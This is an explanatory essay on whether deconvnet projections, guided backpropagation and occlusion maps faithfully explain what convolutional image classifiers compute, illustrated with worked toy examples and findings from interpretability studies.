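# Do Occlusion Maps and Pixel-Space Projections Faithfully Explain What an Image Classifier Computes?

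## What do these two methods claim to show?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "Pomeranian", "tennis ball" or "keyboard". From about 2012 to 2020 the dominant design was the convolutional neural network. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) dates the takeover by a newer design, the transformer, to 2021. Engineers fix the layout of the network, and training on labelled photographs sets the numbers inside it, called weights, so nobody writes rules for telling a dog from a keyboard. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but a person can learn very little from tens of millions of numbers.

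In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) proposed two ways to picture the inner workings of these networks. A deconvnet (short for deconvolutional network) takes one strong internal response to a photograph and carries it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. The resulting image, called a projection, looks like a fragment of the photograph. An occlusion map shows how much the network's output changes when a grey square covers each part of the photograph in turn.

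Both kinds of picture tend to look convincing, but judging whether they show what the network's answer depends on requires some knowledge of what the network computes.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a first-layer filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and sums the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is large when the patch contains the pattern the weights describe, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network then moves the filter by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and computes the next sum, repeating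 this until it has covered the whole photograph.

Each sum passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results for one filter form a grid called a feature map, and each number in the grid is an activation. The network applies the same filter at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than one with separate connections for every pixel (Hadji and Wildes, 2018, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*). A layer has many filters (96 in Zeiler and Fergus's first layer) and produces one feature map for each. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel, which is one filter with its feature map.

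Max pooling then keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a feature map and discards the others, so the map shrinks and the exact position of a pattern matters less. Each later layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps of the layer before it, so its units depend on a wider region of the photograph. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the example of three stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters without pooling, where a unit in the bottom layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the middle layer on 5 by 5, and one in the top layer on 7 by 7.

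After five convolutional layers Zeiler and Fergus's network has 256 feature maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers below it, and a final layer gives one class score, or logit, for each of 1,000 classes. A function called the softmax turns the scores $s$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

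Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one class's score lowers the probability of every other class. In a toy network with three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises from 1 to 3, the probability of the first class drops to 0.26, although its score is still 2.

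### Why Zeiler and Fergus wanted pictures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its 2012 contest supplied 1.3 million of them for training, in 1,000 classes. The winner was a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, now known as AlexNet. It failed to include the right class in its top five guesses for 16.4% of the test photographs, against about 26% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to beat AlexNet. They also found it "deeply unsatisfactory" that nobody could clearly explain why such networks did so well, and they argued that without an explanation, the search for better models came down to trial and error.

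So they inspected its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples lie too far apart, and Zeiler and Fergus blamed AlexNet's stride of 4. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and cut the stride from 4 to 2. On the validation photographs the top-five error of a single network fell from 18.1%, in their own replication of AlexNet, to 16.5%. A combination of several networks reached 14.8% on the test set. (CS231n credits the resulting "ZF Net" with winning the 2013 contest. In the version of their paper published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus themselves described their model as "some way short" of that year's winner.)

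This result supports using the pictures as an engineering aid, but it is rather weak evidence that they explain decisions. First-layer filters are tiny colour images that can be displayed without a deconvnet, so the projections revealed only the aliasing. The improved network also had dense connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had sparse ones, and some of the gain may come from that change. A picture can also expose a fault in a network's layout and still mislead people about why the network classified a particular photograph as a dog.

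Zeiler and Fergus used the occlusion experiments to test whether the classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. For example, a network could do well on photographs of boats by detecting water. Covering the boat and the water separately and comparing the results is an obvious way to find out.

### Three questions behind one picture

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a deconvnet projection shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation", which is a strong claim about one unit and one photograph. They also made projections from the nine places in the validation photographs where each feature map's activation was highest, and concluded from them what the map responds to in general. They argued that, because training had taught the network to tell classes apart, projections "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative", which comes close to a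 claim about the classifier's decision.

These claims answer different questions, and it helps to give each question a name.

- The activation question: which part of this photograph drove this activation?
- The unit question: what does this unit respond to, over all the images it might receive?
- The decision question: what did the classifier's output for this photograph depend on?

For example, a network might classify a photograph of a small fluffy dog on a lawn, with a tennis ball between its paws, as "Pomeranian" with high probability. Somebody picks out a fifth-layer unit with a strong activation and finds that painting out the ball stops the unit from activating, so the answer to the activation question is the ball. They then run the unit over many thousands of other photographs and find that it is also active for lemons and yellow balloons, so the answer to the unit question is something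 like "round yellow things" rather than "tennis balls". Finally, they look at the network's output. The network still returns "Pomeranian" when they paint out the ball, perhaps with a slightly higher probability, since "tennis ball" was a competing class. But the probability falls sharply when they paint out the dog's face, so the decision depended on the face.

All three answers are true of the same network and the same photograph. A projection from that unit might well be a crisp picture of a ball, and that would be a valid answer to the activation question, but a reader would be wrong to think it explained why the network chose the label "Pomeranian". The example is invented, but Zeiler and Fergus ran their occlusion test on a real photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball.

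### Faithful, plausible and causal

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the program computed the forecast.

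The same distinction applies to images. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, describes a plausible heatmap for pneumonia as one that covers the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Suppose the classifier has learned a shortcut and relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. A heatmap over the lungs would then be plausible but unfaithful, because a faithful one would highlight the marker, even though that would look absurd to a radiologist. A close match between a heatmap and the object's outline therefore doesn't show that the heatmap is faithful, a point the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes about scoring heatmaps by how well they locate objects.

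People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The usual test is to change something and observe the effect. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) checked its heatmaps on 200 test images by removing pixels in order of supposed importance and recording how fast the predicted probability fell.

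Philosophers have a general account of causation along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, its core idea is that A causes B if and only if B would change under an appropriate manipulation of A. In the standard example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, but turning the needle by hand does not produce a storm. Similarly, a unit in a network may be active on nearly every photograph that the network classifies as a dog, yet setting it to zero can leave the classification unchanged.

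Networks suit this account unusually well. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation as a complete causal graph from the input to the output probabilities. An experimenter can set any pixel or activation in that graph to any value, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and compute the exact consequence. The causal basis of an output is whatever changes that output under such an intervention, whether a region of the photograph or a unit inside the network. A faithful picture agrees with the causal basis of what it is meant to explain, which is the activation if the picture is meant to explain an activation, and the class score or probability if it is meant to explain a decision.

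The definition leaves open what counts as "appropriate". Every pixel in a photograph must have some value, so the experimenter always compares the dog's face with a replacement, such as grey, grass or a cat's face, and the causal basis may depend on which replacement is used. The choice of output also matters, because the softmax can lower a class's probability without any change in that class's own score.

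Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to look for single counterexamples, because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which images. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, which depends on the interventions one chooses to test. There is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

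### What each method is suited to

A projection in principle answers the activation question. It starts from one activation on one photograph and uses only the layers below that activation. Projections from many photographs also provide evidence on the unit question, as far as the choice of photographs allows. A projection does not address the decision question, because nothing above the chosen unit enters into the calculation. Retraining only the layers above the unit could change how the network classifies the photograph, but the projection would stay the same. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged a related limit in 2014: the method visualises a single activation and leaves out the joint activity of the layer.

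Even for the activation question, a projection alone does not justify the word "caused". A deconvnet never runs the network on an altered photograph, so a projection is not the result of an intervention. Zeiler and Fergus saw the need for a check and used occlusion to provide one.

Occlusion intervenes on an image by covering part of it with a square, and what it shows depends on what the experimenter records. A map of the change in a class score or probability addresses the decision question, and a map of the change in one unit's activation addresses the activation question. Either map applies only to the photograph tested, so occlusion is poorly suited to the unit question unless someone repeats it over a great many images.

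## How does a deconvnet turn an activation into an image?

To carry an activation back to the pixels, a deconvnet uses the classifier's own weights in the opposite direction. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier proposed deconvnets as a way of learning from unlabelled images, but here the deconvnet has nothing to learn. It works on a network whose training is over, with one photograph and one activation at a time:

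1. Run the photograph forward through the network. At every max-pooling layer, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest activation. These records are the pooling switches.
2. Choose one activation and set every other activation in that layer to zero, including those at other positions in the same feature map.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and put zeros everywhere else.
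4. Rectify: set negative values to zero. This step is the backward ReLU.
5. Filter: apply the layer's weights in reverse, which turns a signal on its feature maps into a signal on the maps below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

Max pooling has no exact inverse. Suppose a neighbourhood held the activations 1, 5, 2 and 0. The network passed on the 5, and the switch recorded the second position. If a signal of 7 now arrives from the layer above, unpooling produces 0, 7, 0 and 0. Zeiler and Fergus included step 4 to keep the reconstructed activations non-negative, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

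Step 5 uses the transpose of the weights. The same weight that multiplies a value in the lower layer and adds the result to a unit above on the way up now multiplies that unit's signal and adds the result to the lower layer. If a unit has a signal of 10 and two of its weights are 0.5 and −0.2, it contributes 5 and −2 to the two positions beneath. Each unit therefore adds a scaled copy of its filter to the layer below, and overlapping copies add up.

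After step 1, the photograph affects the result only through the pooling switches and the size of the chosen activation. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the switches are specific to each photograph, which is why a projection resembles a small piece of it. The resemblance is therefore rather weak evidence about the unit, and later experiments suggest that projections change little when they start from a different unit.

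### Nine projections for each feature map

Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and, for each map, printed the projections from its nine strongest activations in a grid, beside the nine image patches they came from. They saw corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects such as keyboards in layer 5.

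The patches vary more than the projections, and comparing the two is most useful when the patches seem to have nothing in common. Zeiler and Fergus give the example of a layer 5 feature map whose nine patches contain assorted foreground objects. The projections show the grass behind those objects, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the map responds to grass, which someone with only the patches might never have considered.

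But they did not cover the grass in those photographs and check whether the activation fell. Their occlusion tests used three other photographs, in which the strongest feature map picked out a dog's face, the text on a car, and faces. "This map responds to grass" is a good hypothesis based on the nine pictures that activated the map most strongly, and they could have tested it easily by covering the grass.

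Zeiler and Fergus also followed feature maps through training by projecting each map's strongest activation at eight stages. Some projections changed suddenly, which Zeiler and Fergus attribute to a different photograph producing the strongest activation. A sudden change in the projection therefore need not mean a sudden change in the unit.

### How a projection differs from a gradient

The gradient of an activation gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works from the activation down to the pixels one layer at a time. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compared backpropagation with the deconvnet layer by layer and found that the two procedures are nearly the same.

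Call the chosen activation $f$, the input to a layer $X_n$ and its output $X_{n+1}$. Write $R$ for the signal that the deconvnet carries downwards. For a convolutional layer with filter $K_n$, whose flipped version is $\widehat{K}_n$, the two rules are:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K}_n \qquad\qquad R_n = R_{n+1} \star \widehat{K}_n$$

The star stands for convolution, and the operation is identical in both. In a max-pooling layer, the output at position $p$ is the largest value in a neighbourhood $\Omega(p)$. A tiny change to any other value leaves the output as it was, so the whole gradient goes to the position of the maximum:

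$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n(s)} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}(p)}\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,s = \arg\max_{q \in \Omega(p)} X_n(q)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is exactly what unpooling with switches does. The two procedures part company only at the ReLU:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\;\mathbf{1}[X_n > 0] \qquad\qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\;\mathbf{1}[R_{n+1} > 0]$$

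The gradient passes back through a ReLU that was on during the forward pass, whatever the gradient's sign, whereas the deconvnet's signal passes whenever it is positive, even if the ReLU was off. Simonyan and colleagues concluded that the gradient is the more general tool, since one can compute it for any unit, including a class score. They used the gradient of the class score to make saliency maps.

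A deconvnet also differs from backpropagation in two smaller ways. It starts from the activation's value, whereas backpropagation starts from 1, which only changes the scale. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet also skips contrast normalisation, a step in their original network that rescales activations relative to the other feature maps.

In a footnote to the 2014 version, they report that they also tried using the forward pass's mask, as the gradient does, and found the pictures "significantly less clear". So they tried something very close to the gradient and chose the alternative because its pictures were clearer. That is a reasonable choice for an engineer looking for aliasing, but it gives no reason to believe that the pictures are faithful, and the gradient at least has a definite meaning as a rate of change.

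A year later, *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which lets a signal through only if the ReLU was on and the signal is positive. In the table, $z$ is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $g$ is the signal arriving from the layer above.

| Method | Signal after the ReLU | Passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]$ | the ReLU was on |
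| Deconvnet | $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$ | the signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | $g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$ | both hold |

Springenberg and colleagues explain that the extra mask blocks contributions from units that lower the activation of interest. They also acknowledge that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. They describe their reconstructions as more accurate, but they judged them by how sharp and recognisable the images looked. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) also treats the sharpness of guided backpropagation as progress.

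### An example with two pixels

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the consequences easier to see. It has two pixels, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 2 \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 0 \qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 4$$

The first hidden unit is active when the left pixel is brighter, the second when the right pixel is brighter, and the third measures overall brightness. Above them sits unit A, which overall brightness inhibits:

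$$A = 4h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3 = 8 + 0 - 4 = 4$$

All three methods start from 1 instead of the activation, which makes them comparable. They multiply it by the weights to get the signal $(4, 2, -1)$ at the hidden units, then apply different rules.

- The gradient's rule removes the signal at $h_2$, which was off, and leaves $(4, 0, -1)$. The first pixel gets $4 - 1 = 3$ and the second gets $-4 - 1 = -5$.
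- The deconvnet's rule removes the negative signal at $h_3$ and leaves $(4, 2, 0)$. The pixels get $4 - 2 = 2$ and $-4 + 2 = -2$.
- Guided backpropagation removes both and leaves $(4, 0, 0)$, so the pixels get $4$ and $-4$.

The gradient is correct for small changes here. Raising $x_1$ from 3 to 4 raises A by 3, and lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 raises A by 5. The deconvnet mistakenly both drops a hidden unit that was affecting A and includes one that was off.

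Unit B differs from A only in that brightness inhibits it more strongly:

$$B = 4h_1 + 2h_2 - 1.5h_3 = 8 + 0 - 6 = 2$$

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (2.5, −5.5) |
| Deconvnet | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |

A and B depend on the pixels in different ways, but their projections differ at most in scale. If the deconvnet starts from the activations, as Zeiler and Fergus's does, it produces $(8, -8)$ for A and $(4, -4)$ for B, and stretching each picture to full contrast makes them identical. When both pixels get brighter by 1, A falls from 4 to 2 and B falls from 2 to −1, which a ReLU would turn into zero. The projections wrongly imply that the pixels' effects would cancel and leave both activations unchanged.

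This proves that one cannot, in general, work out from a projection how an activation depends on the image, but it doesn't show how often the problem matters in a trained network. A real layer has hundreds of feature maps, and the backward ReLU acts on the total signal at each hidden unit, so a negative weight still affects the result when positive ones outweigh it. Inhibition may also be weak. If the weight on $h_3$ were −0.01, the gradient for A would be $(3.99, -4.01)$, and guided backpropagation would be almost exactly right, although the deconvnet would still give $(2, -2)$.

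The gradient in this example is also an incomplete account of what the activation depends on. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers A from 4 to 1, whereas linear extrapolation from the gradient predicts −5. As $x_1$ falls, $h_1$ switches off and $h_2$ switches on, and the gradient at the original image reflects neither change.

Inhibition can also leave a pixel out of the projected image entirely. Suppose a third pixel affects unit A only through a hidden unit with a negative weight. Brightening that pixel lowers A, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both give it a score of zero. Both methods therefore violate sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) define in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as the requirement that a feature which changes the output must receive a nonzero score. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* also notes that both methods fail this requirement,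 and names their high resolution as their main strength.

### Networks without max pooling or ReLUs

The two-pixel network has no max pooling, so it has no switches, and its projection from unit A is always $(2, -2)$ times the activation. For a new image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$, $h_1$ is off, $h_2$ is 3 and $h_3$ is 5, so A is $6 - 5 = 1$. The gradient is $(-3, 1)$, so A would rise if the left pixel were darker or the right one brighter. The deconvnet still gives $(2, -2)$, with both signs wrong. Guided backpropagation gives $(-2, 2)$, because its forward mask blocks the signal through $h_1$, which is off, and passes the signal through $h_2$, which is on.

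Springenberg and colleagues encountered this problem in an ImageNet classifier they had trained with stride-2 convolutions in place of max pooling. Without switches, a deconvnet produced reasonable pictures for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for the higher ones. They suggest that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a fixed picture can capture, while a unit in a high layer responds to many different images. Guided backpropagation worked on this network without switches.

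They then inserted max pooling into the trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches, and guided backpropagation still produced better-looking images. They admit that this comparison may have been unfair because the network had not been trained with pooling. In a control using a network trained with pooling, guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images. Many later convolutional networks use max pooling sparingly. A standard ResNet, for example, has one max-pooling layer near the input, so a deconvnet projection from it has only one set of switches to link it to the photograph.

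Vision transformers raise a more basic difficulty because they use different operations. They cut the photograph into patches and combine information across them through attention, in which the network computes from the image how much weight each patch gives to every other. The original design has no max pooling or ReLUs. As *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) describes, its blocks use GELU in place of ReLUs, which multiplies an input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is no larger than $x$. *DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers, treats this probability as a smooth gate.

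A ReLU turns an input of −0.5 into 0, and its slope there is zero. GELU turns the same input into about −0.15, with a slope of about 0.13, so it provides no on/off mask to use in guided backpropagation. Zeiler and Fergus's reason for the backward ReLU also no longer applies, because GELU activations can be negative.

One could still set negative signals to zero somewhere in a transformer, but the 2013 paper does not specify where. Current methods use their own rules instead. For example, *HiLRP* (2026) passes the signal back through GELU using what it calls an identity rule and treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass.

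### Current tools and recent studies

Software libraries still offer the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. Captum, a library for PyTorch, includes both. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow, includes the deconvnet, and MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, includes guided backpropagation. SignXAI, an explanation library, makes a deconvnet by replacing a model's ReLUs.

By default, these tools start from the network's output for a class rather than an activation in a middle layer, which makes the image more relevant to how the network classifies. But the backward ReLU still discards inhibitory signals, so the image does not show the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel.

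Captum's code changes the backward pass only at components of PyTorch's own ReLU type, so a user who asks for "deconvolution" on a vision transformer with GELU and no ReLUs will get the plain gradient. Captum's documentation warns that it also does not override the gradient of a ReLU written as a function call instead of a separate component, so the same can happen with an ordinary convolutional network whose ReLUs are written that way.

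The MathWorks MATLAB tutorial *Investigate Classification Decisions Using Gradient Attribution Techniques* applies all three rules to a photograph of a dog that the network labels "miniature poodle". Guided backpropagation shows the eyes and nose most clearly, while the Zeiler and Fergus rule gives a much less clear picture. MathWorks nevertheless says the unmodified gradient is probably more reliable for understanding the network's decisions.

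Some 2026 comparisons of explanation methods leave out the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods, including occlusion but neither of these two, on eight convolutional and transformer networks. It found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also has occlusion among its baselines and omits the other two, although either would have run without difficulty in its setup, which used Captum on VGG16, a convolutional network with ReLUs and max pooling. Two studies cannot show how common the methods are in applied work, and Sarpong and Commey's survey still covers both, along with the criticism that they perform poorly in randomisation tests.

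## Does the projection depend on the unit, or mostly on the image?

A projection is computed from the unit it starts from and the pooling switches that the forward pass recorded for the photograph. An experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed. If a projection can be used to answer the activation question, changing the starting unit should change the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this on AlexNet in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), and the picture barely changed in the deeper layers.

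### A different unit in the same photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the deconvnet, the gradient and guided backpropagation as versions of one procedure. On the way up, each layer takes an input $x$, passes on an output $y$, and saves some extra information $r$. On the way down, the reversed layer combines $r$ with the signal $\hat{y}$ from above and returns a signal $\hat{x}$ for the layer below:

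$$\text{forward: } x \mapsto (y, r) \qquad\qquad \text{reversed: } (\hat{y}, r) \mapsto \hat{x}$$

The saved information $r$ is called the bottleneck information because it contains far less than $x$. A max-pooling layer saves its switches, a ReLU saves a mask showing which units were on, and a convolution saves nothing. The deconvnet uses only the switches, while the gradient and guided backpropagation also use the masks.

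The final picture therefore depends on both the starting unit and $r$. Zeiler and Fergus chose photographs that strongly activated their unit, so $r$ already carried indirect information about the unit before the deconvnet ran. A projection might look good entirely because of the choice of photograph.

To separate the two inputs, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house and kept $r$ fixed while varying the starting point. At both the last max-pooling layer and the class scores, they started from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random (provided it gave a picture at all), and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. With every method, the three starting points gave nearly the same picture, and the resemblance was closest in the deeper layer. The mixture is the most telling case, because it corresponds to no single unit and still produced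 much the same picture. They concluded that such pictures are "poor direct characterizations of neurons", particularly of deep ones.

They judged the similarity by eye and gave no measure of it, so this experiment alone leaves open how small the differences were.

Projections from the higher layer covered more of the photograph than those from the lower layer because the network's layout makes higher units depend on a wider region. A network with random weights produced projections of the same extent. So when a projection appears to pick out a particular region, that region may only be the part of the photograph that any unit at that position would depend on.

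### Positions without strengths

The switches record the location of the strongest activation in each neighbourhood, but not its strength. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the switches to phase in a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges in the image recognisable.

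In a deconvnet, the switches supply the positions and the backward ReLU keeps the signs consistent with the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed random positive numbers into the top of a deconvnet, and the output resembled a photograph with scrambled amplitudes.

They also measured how much the bottleneck reveals about the photograph by training separate networks to reconstruct photographs using it. Reconstruction from the switches alone had a 36% lower error than from the masks alone, and using both lowered the error by a further 15%. The deconvnet therefore reuses the more informative record, the switches, which are almost its only link to the photograph.

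However, sharp edges depend more on the backward ReLU than on the switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight variants of the procedure on a photograph of a trilobite. Variants without the backward ReLU gave fuzzy pictures. Guided backpropagation still gave a recognisable trilobite when they ignored the switches and put every value in the centre of its neighbourhood, because it still used the masks. The backward ReLU does the most to make these pictures look like explanations, but it also discards inhibition.

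Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether the methods find the main object, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined it. They ran each method from the highest class score, turned the result into a map of pixel strengths, and passed the map to GrabCut, a program that converts a rough map into a definite outline. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob for every photograph. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both the computed and the true outline, divided by the area inside either.

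| Map given to GrabCut (AlexNet) | IoU (%) | Pixels labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 82.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 82.31 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 75.85 |
| Fixed blob | 46.27 | 78.97 |

The deconvnet scores two points higher than the blob on one measure and three points lower on the other, although the blob does not depend on the photograph. On VGG-16, a deeper network, the deconvnet's IoU was 48.16. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the deconvnet's projections from class scores were nearly uniform across the photograph, while the other two methods picked out the object. They attribute the difference to the ReLU masks, which the deconvnet lacks.

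The low score does not by itself show that the deconvnet is unfaithful, because a match with an object's outline tests only plausibility. But a user who sees a crisp projection is likely to assume that the method has at least located something, and here it scored no better than a blob that is the same for every photograph.

### Why the photograph comes back

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why the starting unit matters so little. They begin with guided backpropagation in a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, then a fully connected layer that gives the class scores, and all its weights are random draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

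Call the filters $w_i$ and the patches of the photograph $y_j$, and let $V_{ijk}$ be the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$. Guided backpropagation from class $k$ sends this signal to patch $j$:

$$\sum_i \max(V_{ijk}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0\,]$$

The argument then takes four steps.

1. The backward ReLU removes every filter with a negative weight to the class. The remaining filters all have positive weights, so they enter the sum with the same sign.
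2. The forward mask removes every filter that was off for this patch. Each remaining filter has a positive product with the patch, which means that it points at least partly in the patch's direction.
3. The sum runs over many filters. Their components at right angles to the patch point every way equally often and cancel, while their components along the patch are all positive and add up. On average, a filter that has passed through the mask contributes

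$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

4. Each patch therefore receives a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies rebuild the photograph. The class enters only through the average of its positive weights, which is about the same for every class.

An example with eight filters shows this. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (3, 1), and the filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives. The first four filters are active because their products with the patch are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and their negatives are inactive. If every weight to the class score is 1, guided backpropagation adds the four active filters and returns the patch, (3, 1). For a patch of (1, 3), the filter (−1, 1) is active instead of (1, −1), and the sum is (1, 3). With so few filters, the match is usually less exact. For example,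 a patch of (2, 1) also gives (3, 1).

Suppose two classes have opposite weights. On the four active filters for the patch (3, 1), class A has weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and class B has −1, 1, −1 and 1.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

Making both pixels slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's, and the gradient correctly reflects both changes. Guided backpropagation produces two pictures that resemble the patch, but neither shows that the classes respond in opposite ways.

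Dividing by $\lVert y \rVert$ makes a faint patch appear in the projection as strongly as a vivid one. Nie and colleagues assume for simplicity that all patches have the same length, so their result is the photograph itself. Without that assumption, the result is the photograph with its local contrast evened out.

The recovery is good only if there are enough filters for the unwanted components to cancel. The number required grows roughly as $p/\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. A 3 by 3 filter in three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters. A fully connected unit has a weight for every pixel, so a fully connected layer needs far more units. On photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a convolutional network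 with 64 filters.

### How max pooling brings in the deconvnet

A deconvnet has no forward mask, so it skips step 2. In the eight-filter example with all weights equal to 1, the negatives stay in the sum and everything cancels to (0, 0). With random weights, the sum is noise. Nie and colleagues show that the deconvnet and the gradient both produce noise in their small network. The deconvnet's filters average to zero because its sum includes filters that were off, while the gradient's contributions average to zero because it keeps the negative class weights.

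Adding a max-pooling layer after the ReLU changes this for the deconvnet. If a filter is on at one of four neighbouring positions and off at the other three, unpooling sends the signal back only to the position where the filter was on. The switches thus block the signal at many of the positions that the missing mask would have blocked, and the deconvnet behaves approximately like guided backpropagation.

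The approximation never becomes exact, no matter how many filters there are, because the switch always records exactly one of the four positions, even if the filter was off at all of them or on at several. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

Their experiments support the argument. In a random three-layer network, the deconvnet turned a photograph of a tabby cat into noise. After they added max pooling, the cat appeared. It also appeared, in fine detail, in a version of VGG-16 with random weights. A recognisable projection is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything, since networks with random weights can produce one too.

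### From random weights to trained ones

Training changes the pictures that the projection produces. Trained filters no longer point in every direction, so a patch that matches none of them activates none of them and is missing from the result. First-layer filters often detect edges, so smooth areas tend to disappear early. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result in a trained network as partial image recovery.

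They tested which layers remove the background by loading VGG-16's trained weights only up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background as they included more trained convolutional layers, but using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. Those layers turn the network's general description of a photograph into separate scores for 1,000 classes, so a visualization that barely depends on their weights can hardly explain why one class scored highest.

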